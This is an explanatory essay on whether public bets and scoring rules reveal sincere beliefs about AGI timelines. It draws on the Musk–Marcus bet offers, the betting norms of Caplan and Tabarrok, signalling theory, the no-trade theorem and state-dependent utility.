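# Public bets and proper scoring rules as tests of sincere belief about AGI timelines

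## Stated timelines, private beliefs and the case for betting

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do virtually all the intellectual work people do. A person's AGI timeline is the set of probabilities they assign to the dates by which such a system will exist. People often shorten it to the median, the year by which they think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. Nobody can check a timeline until its dates have passed, so listeners sometimes ask the forecaster to bet, on the theory that someone who will not bet money on a claim does not believe it. The theory goes back to 1920s philosophy of probability, and in the 2010s a few economists made it a rule of conduct for public debate.

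*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a November 2026 episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast (Patel, 2026), brought together Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. They disagreed mainly about an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. In Patel's summary, Erdil gives around a 20% chance that such a loop will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%.

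The two men's claims in the conversation were less tidy. Erdil gave a 10–20% chance that within the next three years, by late 2029, a loop driven by software alone, with computing power roughly fixed, would pack perhaps ten years of progress into six months. Kokotajlo's main claim was that the full automation of AI research was "slightly more likely than not in 2027", with a large acceleration probably to follow. His host had introduced him as someone who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo corrected this, saying that people will probably lose control of AI unless the companies slow down substantially. Anyone who wanted to bet with either man would first have to settle which of these claims the bet was about.

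The term AGI has the same problem. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030 but calls it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 can already automate all white-collar work.

### Why a public figure may differ from a private one

A credence is the probability a person privately gives to a claim. A stated probability is sincere if it matches the speaker's credence, even if it turns out to be a bad forecast. Posturing means stating a probability that differs from one's credence for its effect on an audience.

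Money is an obvious motive for misstating a timeline. When Erdil appeared on Patel's podcast in 2025, he was launching Mechanize, a company dedicated to automating all work, and Patel discloses in Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* that he had invested in it. Erdil and his co-founder named late dates, 2045 or beyond, though a suspicious listener might have expected early ones from the founders of such a firm. Kokotajlo also acted against his financial interests. According to Patel, in *AI 2027*, he risked millions in equity when he left OpenAI in 2024 and rejected a non-disparagement clause. That is good evidence that he meant his warnings, but much weaker evidence about whether his credence is 55% or 35%.

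Forecasters can also attract more attention with some numbers than with others. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2015) about the minimum wage, argued that advocates exaggerate because a sober estimate, such as a 70% chance that a policy does more good than harm, fails to rouse anyone. A forecaster who wants readers for a warning about AI faces the same temptation. An official or a company employee may instead prefer a later date that alarms nobody. Speakers sometimes separate their personal views from their official roles. Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, spoke as a private citizen when he gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Group loyalty also matters, since someone whose colleagues all say 2030 may lose standing with them by saying 2050.

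A changed forecast doesn't necessarily mean the forecaster was posturing. By November 2026 Erdil's median for full automation was 2040, earlier than the dates he gave the year before. He may have learned something, or the two figures may describe different events. A median of 2040 is also compatible with a 10–20% chance of an explosion within three years, since two people with that median could assign very different probabilities to full automation by 2029.

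### Sincerity, confidence, accuracy and calibration

People arguing about betting tend to confuse sincerity, confidence, accuracy and calibration. A forecast is sincere if the stated probability matches the forecaster's credence. Confidence is how close that credence is to 0 or 100%, so Erdil, at 10–20%, is more confident about the intelligence explosion than someone at 50%, because he is fairly sure it will not come so soon. Accuracy is how close the forecast came to what happened. Calibration is a property of a series of forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if about a fifth of the events he gives 20% occur, about half of those he gives 50% occur, and so on.

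An insincere forecast can still be accurate. Suppose a commentator privately thinks the chance is 20%, says 60% to get on television, and the explosion arrives in 2028. The public forecast was insincere, but it was more accurate than the private one. An explosion in 2028 would also not show that Erdil was badly calibrated, since events with a 20% chance happen one time in five.

On Econlib in 2013, Caplan recommended bets as a good way both to discover "what people really think" and to find out who is right. These are separate aims, and betting achieves the second slowly. Caplan acknowledged this in Bet On It's *What a Bet Shows*, writing that most single bets prove little but a long record proves a great deal. He had then won all 14 of his bets. How much that proves depends on the odds. If every bet had been a coin flip, luck alone would produce such a run about once in 16,000 tries. If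 he had chosen bets in which he was a 90% favourite, he would win all 14 about 23% of the time without any further insight.

### From odds to a probability

The probability implied by a bet's odds is the bettor's own stake divided by the sum of both stakes. A bettor whose credence in winning equals that probability expects to break even in money.

Suppose Kokotajlo assigns a 50% probability, the bottom of his range, to an intelligence explosion before 2029, and Erdil assigns 20%. If Kokotajlo stakes $35 on it and Erdil stakes $65 against it, the implied probability is 35/(35 + 65), or 35%. By his own estimate, Kokotajlo has an even chance of winning $65 or losing $35, for an average gain of $15. Erdil sees an 80% chance of winning $35 and a 20% chance of losing $65, which also averages to a gain of $15. Both should want the bet, provided a dollar is worth the same to them whether or not the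 explosion happens, which is a large assumption in this case.

If both accept the bet, an observer learns only that Kokotajlo's credence is above 35% and Erdil's is below it. To learn either person's exact credence, the observer would have to find the odds at which that person is indifferent between the two sides.

### Belief as a betting rate

That idea is the core of what philosophers call the betting interpretation of belief. *Betting interpretation and the problem of interference* (Rabinowicz and Eriksson, 2014) describes a ticket that costs C and pays a prize S if some proposition is true. The price is fair for a person who would be as willing to sell the ticket as to buy it, and the ratio C/S is then that person's betting rate. Someone for whom 35 cents is the fair price of a ticket that pays $1 if AGI exists by 2030 has, on this interpretation, a credence of 35%.

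Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, worked out the connection between belief and betting in a 1926 essay published in 1931, after his death. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti presented a similar view in lectures in Paris in 1935. Galavotti, in *The notion of subjective probability*, notes that Émile Borel anticipated both in a 1924 book review.

De Finetti also used bets to explain why credences should obey the laws of probability. Suppose someone thinks 60 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if AGI comes by 2030, and also for a ticket that pays $1 if it does not. They will pay $1.20 for the pair and get back exactly $1, losing 20 cents whatever happens. This argument concerns whether a person's credences are consistent with each other, and someone whose credences are consistent can still misreport all of them.

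### The tax on bullshit and the Bettor's Oath

Using bets against insincere talk owes much to the 2012 US presidential election. Nate Silver, then a forecaster at the *New York Times*, gave Barack Obama a 73.6% chance of re-election. The television host Joe Scarborough thought the race was 50-50 and called Silver a partisan "joke". According to The Week's *Was Nate Silver wrong to offer Joe Scarborough a bet*, Silver responded by offering to bet $1,000, later $2,000, for the Red Cross. Equal stakes imply a probability of 50%, so the offer could show only that Silver favoured Obama. To show that he believed 73.6%, he would have had to offer odds of about 2.8 to 1.

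The newspaper's public editor objected that the wager would help critics who wanted to paint Silver as a partisan. The economist Alex Tabarrok replied in Marginal Revolution's *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012) that a well-designed bet does the opposite. Silver should have been happy to take either side at the odds his model implied, so a coin toss could decide which. Tabarrok also proposed that the *Times* bet part of Silver's salary at those odds, on a randomly chosen side, and reveal the bet to him only after the election. Silver would then have no stake in who won and a strong interest in a good forecast. Tabarrok argued more generally that a bet costs a bullshitter more than it costs an honest speaker, so willingness to bet signals honest belief.

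The coin toss weakens that last step. Suppose a forecaster privately thinks an event has a 50% chance but announces 75%, with $100 in the pot. If he has to bet on the event, he stakes $75 to win $25 and expects to lose $25. If he has to bet against it, he stakes $25 to win $75 and expects to gain $25. A fair coin averages the two to zero, whatever number he announces. Exaggerating only makes his swings larger, which matters if he dislikes risk. The swings are smallest when the announced number equals his credence, which links the bet to the scoring rules that statisticians use to reward honest forecasts. The tax is larger when a critic picks the side. A critic who thinks the chance is 50% will bet against the event, so the forecaster always has to bet on it, with an expected loss of $25. He may still accept that loss if the exaggeration is worth more than $25 to him.

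In Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs*, Tabarrok conceded that the bets of a man named Noah revealed nothing about his beliefs, because Noah had hedged them so that he could not lose. Tabarrok thought such cases were unusual, because many bets have no close substitute in other markets. He also claimed that the tax has a second benefit, since people who expect a challenge think more carefully before they speak.

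Caplan's *The Bettor's Oath* (Econlib, 2012) commits the speaker, when challenged, to bet on his statements, refine them or recant. The option to refine matters for AGI, where much of the disagreement is about what the words mean. The speaker must also assign probabilities whenever anyone asks, state his caveats before betting rather than after losing, and not shame the loser of a bet. The oath allows a 3% probability that something in it is wrong, and a reader asked whether Caplan would give 32 to 1, almost exactly the odds that 3% implies. Caplan was harsher in a 2016 Econlib post, calling intellectuals who refuse to bet on their beliefs "tricksters, frauds, phonies, eels, and blowhards".

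The economist Tyler Cowen feared that a duty to bet would become a tax on ideas. Caplan replied in Bet On It's *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?* that the tax would fall on people who think out loud and then refuse to back down when listeners criticise them constructively. His answer is reasonable for people who can recant, but it works less well for those who stand by a claim and have another reason not to bet. One such reason, given by a reader of the oath, is that the people most eager to accept an open offer will be those who know more than the person making it. Another writer on Econlib compared the demand for bets to boys who dare Freddy to pull Mary's ponytail and call him afraid when he refuses, though he might just be kind.

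### Evidence of belief and belief itself

Ramsey thought bets were a sound but inexact way to measure belief. An extra pound means less to someone who already has many, some people enjoy gambling and others dislike it, and the offer of a bet may itself change the person's opinion. *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief* develops the last problem. A person's credence in a claim can differ from her credence that the claim would be true if she were to bet on it, given that she has the chance to bet. Suppose an employee of an AI company offers a stranger generous odds against a breakthrough this year. The stranger may have thought a breakthrough likely before the offer, but may now suspect that the employee knows something. If she declines, her refusal reflects her credence after the offer rather than the earlier credence the observer wanted to measure.

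Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek raised a more fundamental objection in *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007). They imagined a Zen monk who has opinions about the world but no preferences. No prize could move him to bet, yet he believes some things more strongly than others. Eriksson and Hájek concluded that degree of belief is a basic concept that can't be defined in terms of betting, although bets can still be evidence of it. If they are right, a forecaster who turns down a bet on AGI may still hold the credence he announced, and an observer has to consider what else could explain the refusal.

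## When a stake separates sincere forecasters from posturing ones

A bet can be evidence of what someone believes only if it costs an insincere speaker more than a sincere one. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), a paper on education and wages, sets out the principle. In its example, able workers produce 2 units and other workers produce 1, whatever their schooling. A course of length y costs the less able y, in effort as well as money, and costs the able y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who has completed a required length of schooling and 1 to everyone else. If the required length is between 1 and 2, the extra pay of 1 is enough to make the able take the course but not the less able, so the employer can tell them apart. If schooling cost everyone the same, everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing.

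### The separation condition

Applying this to forecasts requires several assumptions. A speaker announces a probability s, privately believes p, and would gain B dollars if his audience believed him. The audience will believe him only if he accepts a bet at odds fair to someone whose credence is s. He will pay if he loses, and he gains nothing from the bet except money and the audience's trust.

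Let N be the total pot. The speaker stakes sN and his opponent stakes (1 − s)N. By his private reckoning he wins (1 − s)N with probability p and loses sN with probability 1 − p, which averages to a loss of (s − p)N. For a sincere speaker s equals p and the expected loss is zero. The bet therefore deters posturing only if

(s − p) × N > B

Suppose a commentator says there is a 50% chance of AGI by 2030 but privately believes 10%, and he and an opponent each stake $500, for a pot of $1,000. By his private estimate, he has a 10% chance of winning $500 and a 90% chance of losing $500, so he expects to lose $400. That would deter him if exaggerating earned him a $200 speaking fee, but if it earned him a $5,000 contract, the pot would have to exceed $12,500 to deter him. Smaller exaggerations cost less. A commentator who believes 45% and says 50% expects to lose only $50 on the $1,000 pot.

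A bet large enough to deter the founder of an AI company from exaggerating may be impractical. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025) relays a report that Elon Musk told staff at his AI company, xAI, that it was attracting $20 billion to $30 billion a year in funding. Suppose a founder who raises $20 billion can get 1% more, or $200 million, by announcing a 50% chance when he believes 10%. If he values that money as his own, only a pot above $500 million would deter him, and his critic would have to put up half of it. Even if he values the extra funding at a tenth of its amount, the pot has to exceed $50 million, and few critics of AI forecasts could put up half of that.

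Another drawback of odds that are exactly fair to s is that a sincere speaker expects to gain nothing from them, so any inconvenience is a reason to decline. If the two sides settle on an implied probability of 30% in the commentator's case, he stakes $300 against $700. A sincere believer in 50% then expects to gain $200, and a posturer who believes 10% expects to lose $200. The deterrent is half as strong as before, but a sincere speaker now has a reason to accept, which makes a refusal somewhat more suspicious.

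### The challenge to Elon Musk

At the end of May 2022 Musk tweeted that he expected AGI by 2029. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and persistent critic of AI forecasts, offered to bet $100,000 against it. In Marcus's open letter *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, he listed tasks that he thought AI would still be unable to do in 2029:

- follow a film and explain its characters and conflicts
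- answer questions about a novel reliably
- cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

Musk would win if AI managed at least three. Two years later Marcus added that a single system would have to do all three.

The technology writer Vivek Wadhwa matched the stake, others joined, and within a week the offer had reached $500,000. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, told Musk to take the bet if he believed his pronouncements, and otherwise to admit that they were hunches. Musk did not reply, and The Next Web (2022) called him "the world's richest blusterer".

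Wadhwa, writing for Duke CE, described the offer as an even-money bet, so Musk would have put $500,000 into a pot of $1 million. If he privately believed the chance was 10%, he would have expected to lose $400,000. That would be a serious deterrent for most people, but Wadhwa and Marcus called half a million dollars "chump change" for Musk. Accepting would have been cheap advertising, and so poor evidence that he meant what he said. Even if Musk was sincere, he had little reason to accept. With a credence of 60% he would have expected to gain $100,000, and a reader of Marcus's newsletter later remarked that even $1 million was not worth thirty minutes of his time. The tasks in the bet also differed from Musk's claim, since someone can expect AGI by 2029 and still doubt that a robot will be able to cook in any kitchen by then.

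Larger offers followed. In April 2024, as Morris (2024) reported in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, Musk guessed that AI would surpass any one human around the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet $1 million against this, and in his letter *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* he announced that the investor Damion Hankejh would raise the sum to $10 million. At even odds, a posturer who gave the forecast only a 10% chance of coming true would expect to lose $8 million by accepting. On 31 August 2026 Musk forecast that AI would do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, and Marcus offered to bet another $1 million. Musk had answered neither offer when Marcus (2026) wrote *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* two days later.

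Musk would have lost the 2024 bet. In January 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026) noted that chatbots had not become smarter than humans on schedule. He had also told a Google manager in May 2024 that AGI would come "next year", and by December 2025, according to Gizmodo, he was saying xAI might reach it in 2026. PPC Land's *Musk predicts AI will surpass all humanity by 2030 in Davos talk* (2026) reports that he promised AI smarter than any individual human by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest. Marcus regards the August forecast as the old one with a new date, but it is narrower because it excludes physical work, and it is more demanding about digital work. The 2029 forecast that started the dispute is still open.

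The missed dates are much stronger evidence about Musk's accuracy than about his sincerity. In *How good is Elon Musk at predicting the future*, Greenberg and Travis M. collected 43 of his predictions whose deadlines had passed and found that 7, or 16%, had come true on time. Musk has said that he aims for the date by which he has a 50% chance of being right. If the 43 predictions were independent and each had an even chance, the probability of so few coming true would be less than 1 in 200,000. They are not independent, since many concern the same Tesla products, but bad luck is still an unlikely explanation. Musk may be badly overconfident, or he may name dates he doesn't believe in because, as Marcus suspects, they push up his share prices. A bet large enough to matter to him could help distinguish these explanations, because he would expect to win it if he were overconfident.

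### Offering, accepting and refusing

A bet puts money at risk only if someone accepts it. The expected loss from offering a bet is therefore the expected loss from the bet itself multiplied by the chance that someone accepts. If the commentator in the earlier example challenges a celebrity who has a 1% chance of accepting, his expected loss falls from $400 to $4. One reader of Marcus's 2024 letter offered to put up $50 million, but only if the money came from venture capitalists.

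Marcus's first offer was a fairly strong signal of his doubts, since Musk might have accepted and the money was, as he and Wadhwa wrote, real money to them. His later offers were weaker signals because Musk had already ignored him once. The offers also brought attention. The 2022 letter had close to 10,000 views within hours, and VentureBeat's *Elon Musk weighed in on artificial general intelligence* quoted Marcus saying it would be "terrific fun" if Musk responded. Nothing suggests that Marcus is insincere, but his long record of sceptical writing is better evidence of his sincerity than an offer to someone who doesn't answer. An offer open to anyone, with the stake already held by a third party, would be a stronger signal.

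Refusing a bet is only weak evidence that a forecaster is posturing, because sincere forecasters often refuse too. Suppose 20% of sincere forecasters accept a challenge and only 2% of posturing ones do, and an observer initially thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be either. An acceptance raises the probability that he is sincere from 50% to 91%, but a refusal raises the probability that he is posturing only from 50% to 55%. The real percentages are unknown, but refusals seem to be common. In a tweet quoted by Econlib (2013), Caplan complained that "getting wrong people to bet is like pulling teeth".

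### Innocent reasons to refuse

A sincere forecaster may still refuse to bet because gambling is illegal where they live, Islam forbids it, their employer may not want staff to bet on its products, or they simply dislike it. Caplan wrote on Econlib that he believed only fools gambled until he met the economist Robin Hanson. By the standard he now holds, he would have been a fraud then, no matter how sincere his opinions were. A reader replied that someone can be very confident and still hate the risk of losing.

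Someone can also turn down a bet they expect to win because better odds are available elsewhere. Another Econlib reader wrote that if he had been sure in September 2012 that Mitt Romney would win the presidency, he would still have turned down an even-money bet on Romney, because betting sites offered better odds.

The loser may also refuse to pay. The podcaster Sam Harris says that early in the COVID-19 pandemic Musk bet him $1 million against a $1,000 bottle of tequila that the United States would see fewer than 35,000 cases. The odds imply that Musk was at least 99.9% sure. Nolan (2025) reports in *Elon Musk bet me $1 million the U.S. would not see 35,000* that Harris texted Musk a few weeks later, when the country had about 600,000 cases and 35,000 deaths, and got no reply. Musk's representatives did not immediately respond to a request for comment. If the account is accurate, Musk has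 no general objection to betting, which rules out some of the innocent explanations for his silence towards Marcus. It also gives anyone he challenges a good reason to ask for the money in advance. Otherwise the separation condition fails, since a posturer who never intends to pay has nothing to lose. In the $1,000 example, he would still have a 10% chance of collecting $500.

### The no-trade theorem

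A forecaster may also refuse a bet because the other person's eagerness worries him. *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982) proves a theorem that supports this worry. It considers traders who dislike risk and have already made every exchange that benefits them all. They then receive private information, and they agree on how such information bears on the question. The new information cannot lead them to trade again, provided that everyone knows the trade is acceptable to everyone, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The only motive left would be to profit at someone else's expense, and the other side's willingness to bet is a sign that they know something.

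Their example is an even-money $1 bet between two traders, Anna and Ben. Anna wins if a claim is true, and Ben wins if it is false. A hidden signal takes a value from 1 to 5, and each trader gets only partial information about it.

| Signal | Chance of this signal and a true claim | Chance of this signal and a false claim | What Anna learns | What Ben learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 1 or 2 | 1 |
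| 2 | 5% | 15% | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 5% | 5% | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 15% | 5% | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 5% | 20% | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose the signal is 3. Anna knows only that it is 3 or 4, so she thinks the claim is two-thirds likely to be true. Ben knows only that it is 2 or 3, so he thinks the claim is two-thirds likely to be false. The bet seems good to both of them.

But Anna can work out when Ben would accept. If he knew the signal was 1, he would refuse, because the claim would then be 80% likely to be true. So if Anna has learned "1 or 2" and Ben accepts, the signal must be 2. She would then have only a 25% chance of winning, so she should refuse. By the same reasoning, Ben should refuse when he has learned "4 or 5". Anna, who has in fact learned "3 or 4", can therefore infer that Ben will accept only if the signal is 3. At 3 the claim is as likely to be true as false, so her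 confidence falls from two-thirds to one half, and so does his. If they dislike risk even slightly, both decline, although each sincerely favoured a different side before considering how the other would bet.

The economist Milton Harris called the result the Groucho Marx theorem, after Groucho's remark that he would never join a club that would have him as a member.

The theorem rules out bets that people make only because they have private information, but other bets on AGI can still be rational. Two forecasters who have never bet with each other can both expect to gain if they reach different probabilities from the same public evidence. They can also bet if they disagree about what a piece of evidence means, as people who argue about AI often do. The theorem applies best when one side has inside information, so an outsider can refuse to bet with an AI company's employee and still be sincere.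 It is a weaker excuse for Musk, who runs an AI company and probably knows more about unreleased systems than Marcus does.

### Charity, concession and reputation as stakes

Some people who object to gambling for profit will agree to a bet if the loser pays a charity. Kevin Kelly, co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, offered to host the bet against Musk on his site for long-term wagers, where winnings go to charity. Suppose the loser of the $1,000 bet gives his $500 to the winner's chosen charity, and each side values a dollar given to its own charity at 50 cents and a dollar given to the other's at nothing. Someone who sincerely puts his chance of winning at 50% is equally likely to gain $250 in value or lose $500, so he expects to lose $125 on average. The posturer, who privately puts his chance at 10%, expects to lose $425. The bet now costs both of them something and costs the posturer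 more, as in Spence's account of schooling. It separates them if being believed is worth more than $125 and less than $425 to each.

A charitable stake is a much weaker test of sincerity if the loser may pick the charity. He might choose one he already supports and deduct the $500 from what he would have given it anyway.

A promise to admit error in public can also separate sincere forecasters from posturing ones. If a speaker would pay $1,000 to avoid the embarrassment, making the promise carries an expected loss equivalent to $500 if he thinks his forecast has a 50% chance of being right, and $900 if he thinks it has a 10% chance. People who can't spare the money for a bet can still make the promise. But someone who doesn't mind being wrong in public gives up nothing by making it.

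Reputation can serve as a stake without any special agreement. Spence treated signalling costs as a substitute for a reputation for reliability, which prominent people can build up but job applicants usually can't. On that view, a famous forecaster already has a stake in every forecast he makes, though its size depends on whether his audience keeps track of his record. Musk had 218 million followers when Greenberg and Travis M. counted his misses, and investors were reportedly putting billions into xAI after he had let several dates slip. Marcus complains that journalists usually report the new date without mentioning the old one. If so, a missed forecast does little harm to Musk, and his reputation isn't evidence of his sincerity in the way Spence had in mind.

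### When the bet is the performance

The separation condition assumed that a bettor gains only money and the audience's trust from a bet, but public bets often bring other benefits. Noah Smith, the economist whose hedged wagers Tabarrok had discussed, explained his reasons for making them in *Bets do not necessarily reveal beliefs* (2013). He made one largely to publicise low inflation and have an excuse to go out for pizza, and he made the offsetting $20 bet so that he could write blog posts about it. Smith endorsed Cowen's view that "portfolios reveal beliefs, bets reveal personality traits and public posturing". In *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation*, Caplan challenged Smith and Cowen to show what they could learn from a random person's portfolio.

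One of Caplan's own bets shows how little an insincere bet can cost. In February 2016 the journalist Steve Pearlstein bet him $50 at even odds that Ted Cruz would win the Republican presidential nomination. Betting markets gave Cruz about a 10% chance, so the same $50 could have won roughly $450 there. Readers of Caplan (2016) wondered why Pearlstein had accepted even odds, and one suggested that an appearance on a widely read blog was worth something to him. Another doubted that a professional commentator would enjoy being introduced as the loser of a bet. Pearlstein may have believed that Cruz would win, as he said. But if he privately agreed with the markets, he was paying only $40 in expectation for the publicity.

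If an accepted bet brings publicity worth A dollars, it deters posturing only if (s − p)N exceeds A + B. Posturing is harder to deter when the audience takes bets as proof of sincerity, because that trust raises B for anyone willing to pay for a bet.

In a private bet, with no audience to impress, A and B are both close to zero. With a $10 pot, posturing then costs the commentator $4 and gains him nothing, so he has a reason to bet on what he really thinks. He can still say 50% in public while betting at 10% in private, so the bet reveals his exaggeration to whoever arranged it but doesn't prevent it. Economists used similar private choices in 2011, when they offered members of a doomsday movement money before or after the predicted date. A bettor who expects the result to leak still has a reason to posture, and $4 may be too little to make him think carefully. The loser can also refuse to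 pay without anyone noticing, as Harris says happened to him, unless a third party holds both stakes from the start.

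## Betting odds when AGI changes what money is worth

The calculations so far assume that a dollar is worth the same to a bettor in every future. That is close enough for most bets. Someone who bets on an election, for example, will have much the same job and bills whoever wins. But AGI could make a forecaster rich, unemployed or dead, so a sensible bettor considers how much money would be worth to them in each case before offering odds.

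The relative value of money, m, is what an extra dollar is worth to a bettor if AGI arrives, divided by what it is worth to her if AGI does not arrive. Her odds reveal her credence only when m is 1.

### The price of a dollar that comes with AGI

Suppose a ticket pays $1 if AGI exists by 2030, and a buyer with credence p agrees to pay x for it when the outcome is known. If AGI arrives, she is ahead by 1 − x dollars, each worth m to her. If it does not, she is behind by x dollars, each worth 1. She gains on average as long as pm(1 − x) is greater than (1 − p)x, so the highest price she will pay is

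x = pm / (pm + 1 − p)

When m is 1, x equals p. The formula is easier to remember in terms of odds. The odds at which she will bet, x/(1 − x), are her real odds, p/(1 − p), multiplied by m.

A bettor who gives AGI a 60% chance may expect it to make her so rich that an extra dollar would be worth only a tenth as much to her as it would be without AGI. She would then pay at most 0.06/0.46, or about 13 cents, for a bet that pays $1 if AGI arrives. Anyone who read that price as her probability would take her for a sceptic. If she expects AGI to kill everyone, or to bring such abundance that money buys nothing more, the payout is worth nothing to her, and she will pay nothing for the bet whether her credence is 1% or 99%.

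The bias can also run the other way, so that someone will pay more for a bet on AGI than his probability alone would justify. Suppose a translator gives AGI a 20% chance but expects to lose his wages if it arrives, which would make an extra dollar worth three times as much to him. He will pay up to (0.2 × 3) / (0.2 × 3 + 0.8), or about 43 cents, for a ticket that pays $1 if AGI arrives, because the ticket insures him against losing his job.

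If these two people meet, the translator, who thinks AGI is unlikely, will gladly buy the ticket from the believer at 30 cents. Both have acted sensibly, but each has bet against their own forecast, so an observer who infers their opinions from the bet will get them backwards.

The table gives the highest price, in cents, for various credences and relative values of money.

| Credence in AGI | m = 0 | m = 0.1 | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 3 |
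|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 2 | 11 | 20 | 43 |
| 60% | 0 | 13 | 43 | 60 | 82 |
| 90% | 0 | 47 | 82 | 90 | 96 |

A price of 43 cents is consistent with a credence of 20% if m is 3 and with a credence of 60% if m is 0.5, so the price alone is not enough to work out either the credence or m. An observer who knew only that m was between 0.1 and 3 could conclude from this price that the credence was between 20% and 88%.

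The imaginary bet between Kokotajlo and Erdil, in which Kokotajlo stakes $35 against Erdil's $65, is fragile for the same reason. Kokotajlo, whose credence is 50%, expects to gain only if a dollar after an intelligence explosion is worth at least 54% of a dollar without one. Erdil, whose credence is 20%, expects to gain only if such a dollar is worth less than 2.15 ordinary ones. Kokotajlo could therefore turn down the bet and still sincerely believe what he said about 2027.

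### What determines the relative value of money

Economists often simplify by assuming that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. On that assumption, m is 0.1 for someone AGI would make ten times richer and 3 for someone whose income it would cut to a third.

Existing investments therefore affect the price. Suppose a woman with a credence of 60% owns AI shares and would have $600,000 if AGI arrived and $100,000 if it did not. Her m is one sixth, and she will pay only 20 cents for the ticket. Extra money would be of little use to her if AGI arrived, because her shares would already have paid off.

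For most people m, the value of a dollar if AGI arrives relative to its value if it doesn't, is an average over several things AGI might do. Someone might think that AGI, if it comes, has a 30% chance of causing extinction (where a dollar is worth nothing), a 50% chance of bringing abundance (where it is worth 0.1) and a 20% chance of eliminating her wages (where it is worth 3). Her m is then 0.65, and with a 60% credence in AGI she will pay up to 49 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it arrives. If she raises the chance of extinction to 65% and scales down the other two in proportion, m halves and her price falls to 33 cents, even though her credence in AGI has not changed. To correct her price for m, an observer would have to know what she thinks AGI will do, which is often what people are arguing about.

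Real bettors may not adjust their odds for what money would be worth after AGI. *Belief elicitation in experiments* (Blanco 2010) tested whether laboratory subjects with money at stake in other decisions would use their stated beliefs as a hedge. Many did when the opportunity was obvious and the incentive strong, but otherwise hedging was not a major problem. A forecaster who bets $20 with a friend may never think about what $20 would buy after AGI, and his odds may then be close to his credence. The distortion is more likely with large stakes and with people who have thought hard about how AGI would change their lives, which are the bets and forecasters that listeners care about most.

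### State-dependent utility

Economists call this problem state-dependent utility, because the usefulness of money depends on which state of the world comes about. The problem is older than the debate about AGI. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage published a theorem that derives a person's credences from her choices among bets. The mathematician Robert Aumann objected in a letter to Savage, using the example of a man whose wife faces a dangerous operation. The man's bets on her survival depend partly on how likely he thinks she is to survive and partly on what money would be worth to him if she died.

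In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2015) considers several versions of the case. In the following three, the husband believes the operation is as likely to fail as to succeed.

Consider a husband who would be too devastated to care about money if his wife died. He will pay nothing for a ticket that pays out only if she dies, so Savage's method assigns him a credence of zero in her death.

A downhearted husband would get half as much out of each dollar, so he would pay 33 cents for the ticket. That price would make him appear to think the operation will probably succeed.

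A cautious husband would become more averse to risk, which makes m vary with the size of the prize. In Baccelli's example, one bet pays if the operation fails, and the other pays if an event with a 10% chance occurs, which can happen only if his wife lives. He prefers the second bet when the prize is $100 and the first when it is $9. Judging by these choices, he would seem to think failure has less than a 10% chance when the prize is large but more than a 10% chance when it is small.

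Baccelli also describes a local expert on a foreign election who believes a certain candidate will win but regards his victory as such a disaster that no payoff would matter to her afterwards. Anyone who took her bets as a guide would expect him to lose. A forecaster who expects AGI to be fatal is in the same position.

The distortion can be large. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, imagines a woman who thinks her paralysed husband has a 10% chance of recovery. She will pay at most $10,000 for an insurance policy that pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. Someone who ignored m would infer that she gives him a 90% chance of recovery. Her behaviour makes sense if a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers as it is if he stays paralysed.

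More bets would not help an observer distinguish the person with a credence of 60% and an m of 0.5 from the translator with a credence of 20% and an m of 3. For both, a dollar paid if AGI arrives counts for 0.75 of a dollar paid if it does not, because 0.6 × 0.5/0.4 and 0.2 × 3/0.8 both equal 0.75. They would therefore make the same choice from any menu of bets on AGI.

So unless something is known about m, no payment scheme for forecasts can guarantee that telling the truth is each participant's best strategy, a property called incentive compatibility. Tsakas proves this in a few lines. Any scheme that pays people according to the probability they report and what then happens offers them a menu of bets. The two people above rank that menu identically, so if one of them does best by reporting 60%, so does the other, who believes 20%. The economists Edi Karni and Zvi Safra state this conclusion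 in the title of their 1996 paper, *The impossibility of experimental elicitation of subjective probabilities*.

Savage's theorem still produces a single probability for each event because it assumes that m is 1. Karni (1996), in *Probabilities and Beliefs*, calls this assumption a tacit convention that the theorem's axioms do not imply, and concludes that the resulting probabilities need not represent anyone's beliefs. Savage conceded to Aumann that the problem was serious, but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along."

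Some theorists have replied that this ambiguity does no harm. Every combination of credence and m that fits a person's choices also predicts the same future choices, so an economist who only wants to predict behaviour can use whichever is convenient. Tsakas answers that people often want an expert's belief for their own decisions. An investor asks a property expert about house prices to decide what to buy, not to predict the expert's bets. The same is true of anyone who asks a forecaster about AGI before choosing a career.

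### Changing the form of the bet

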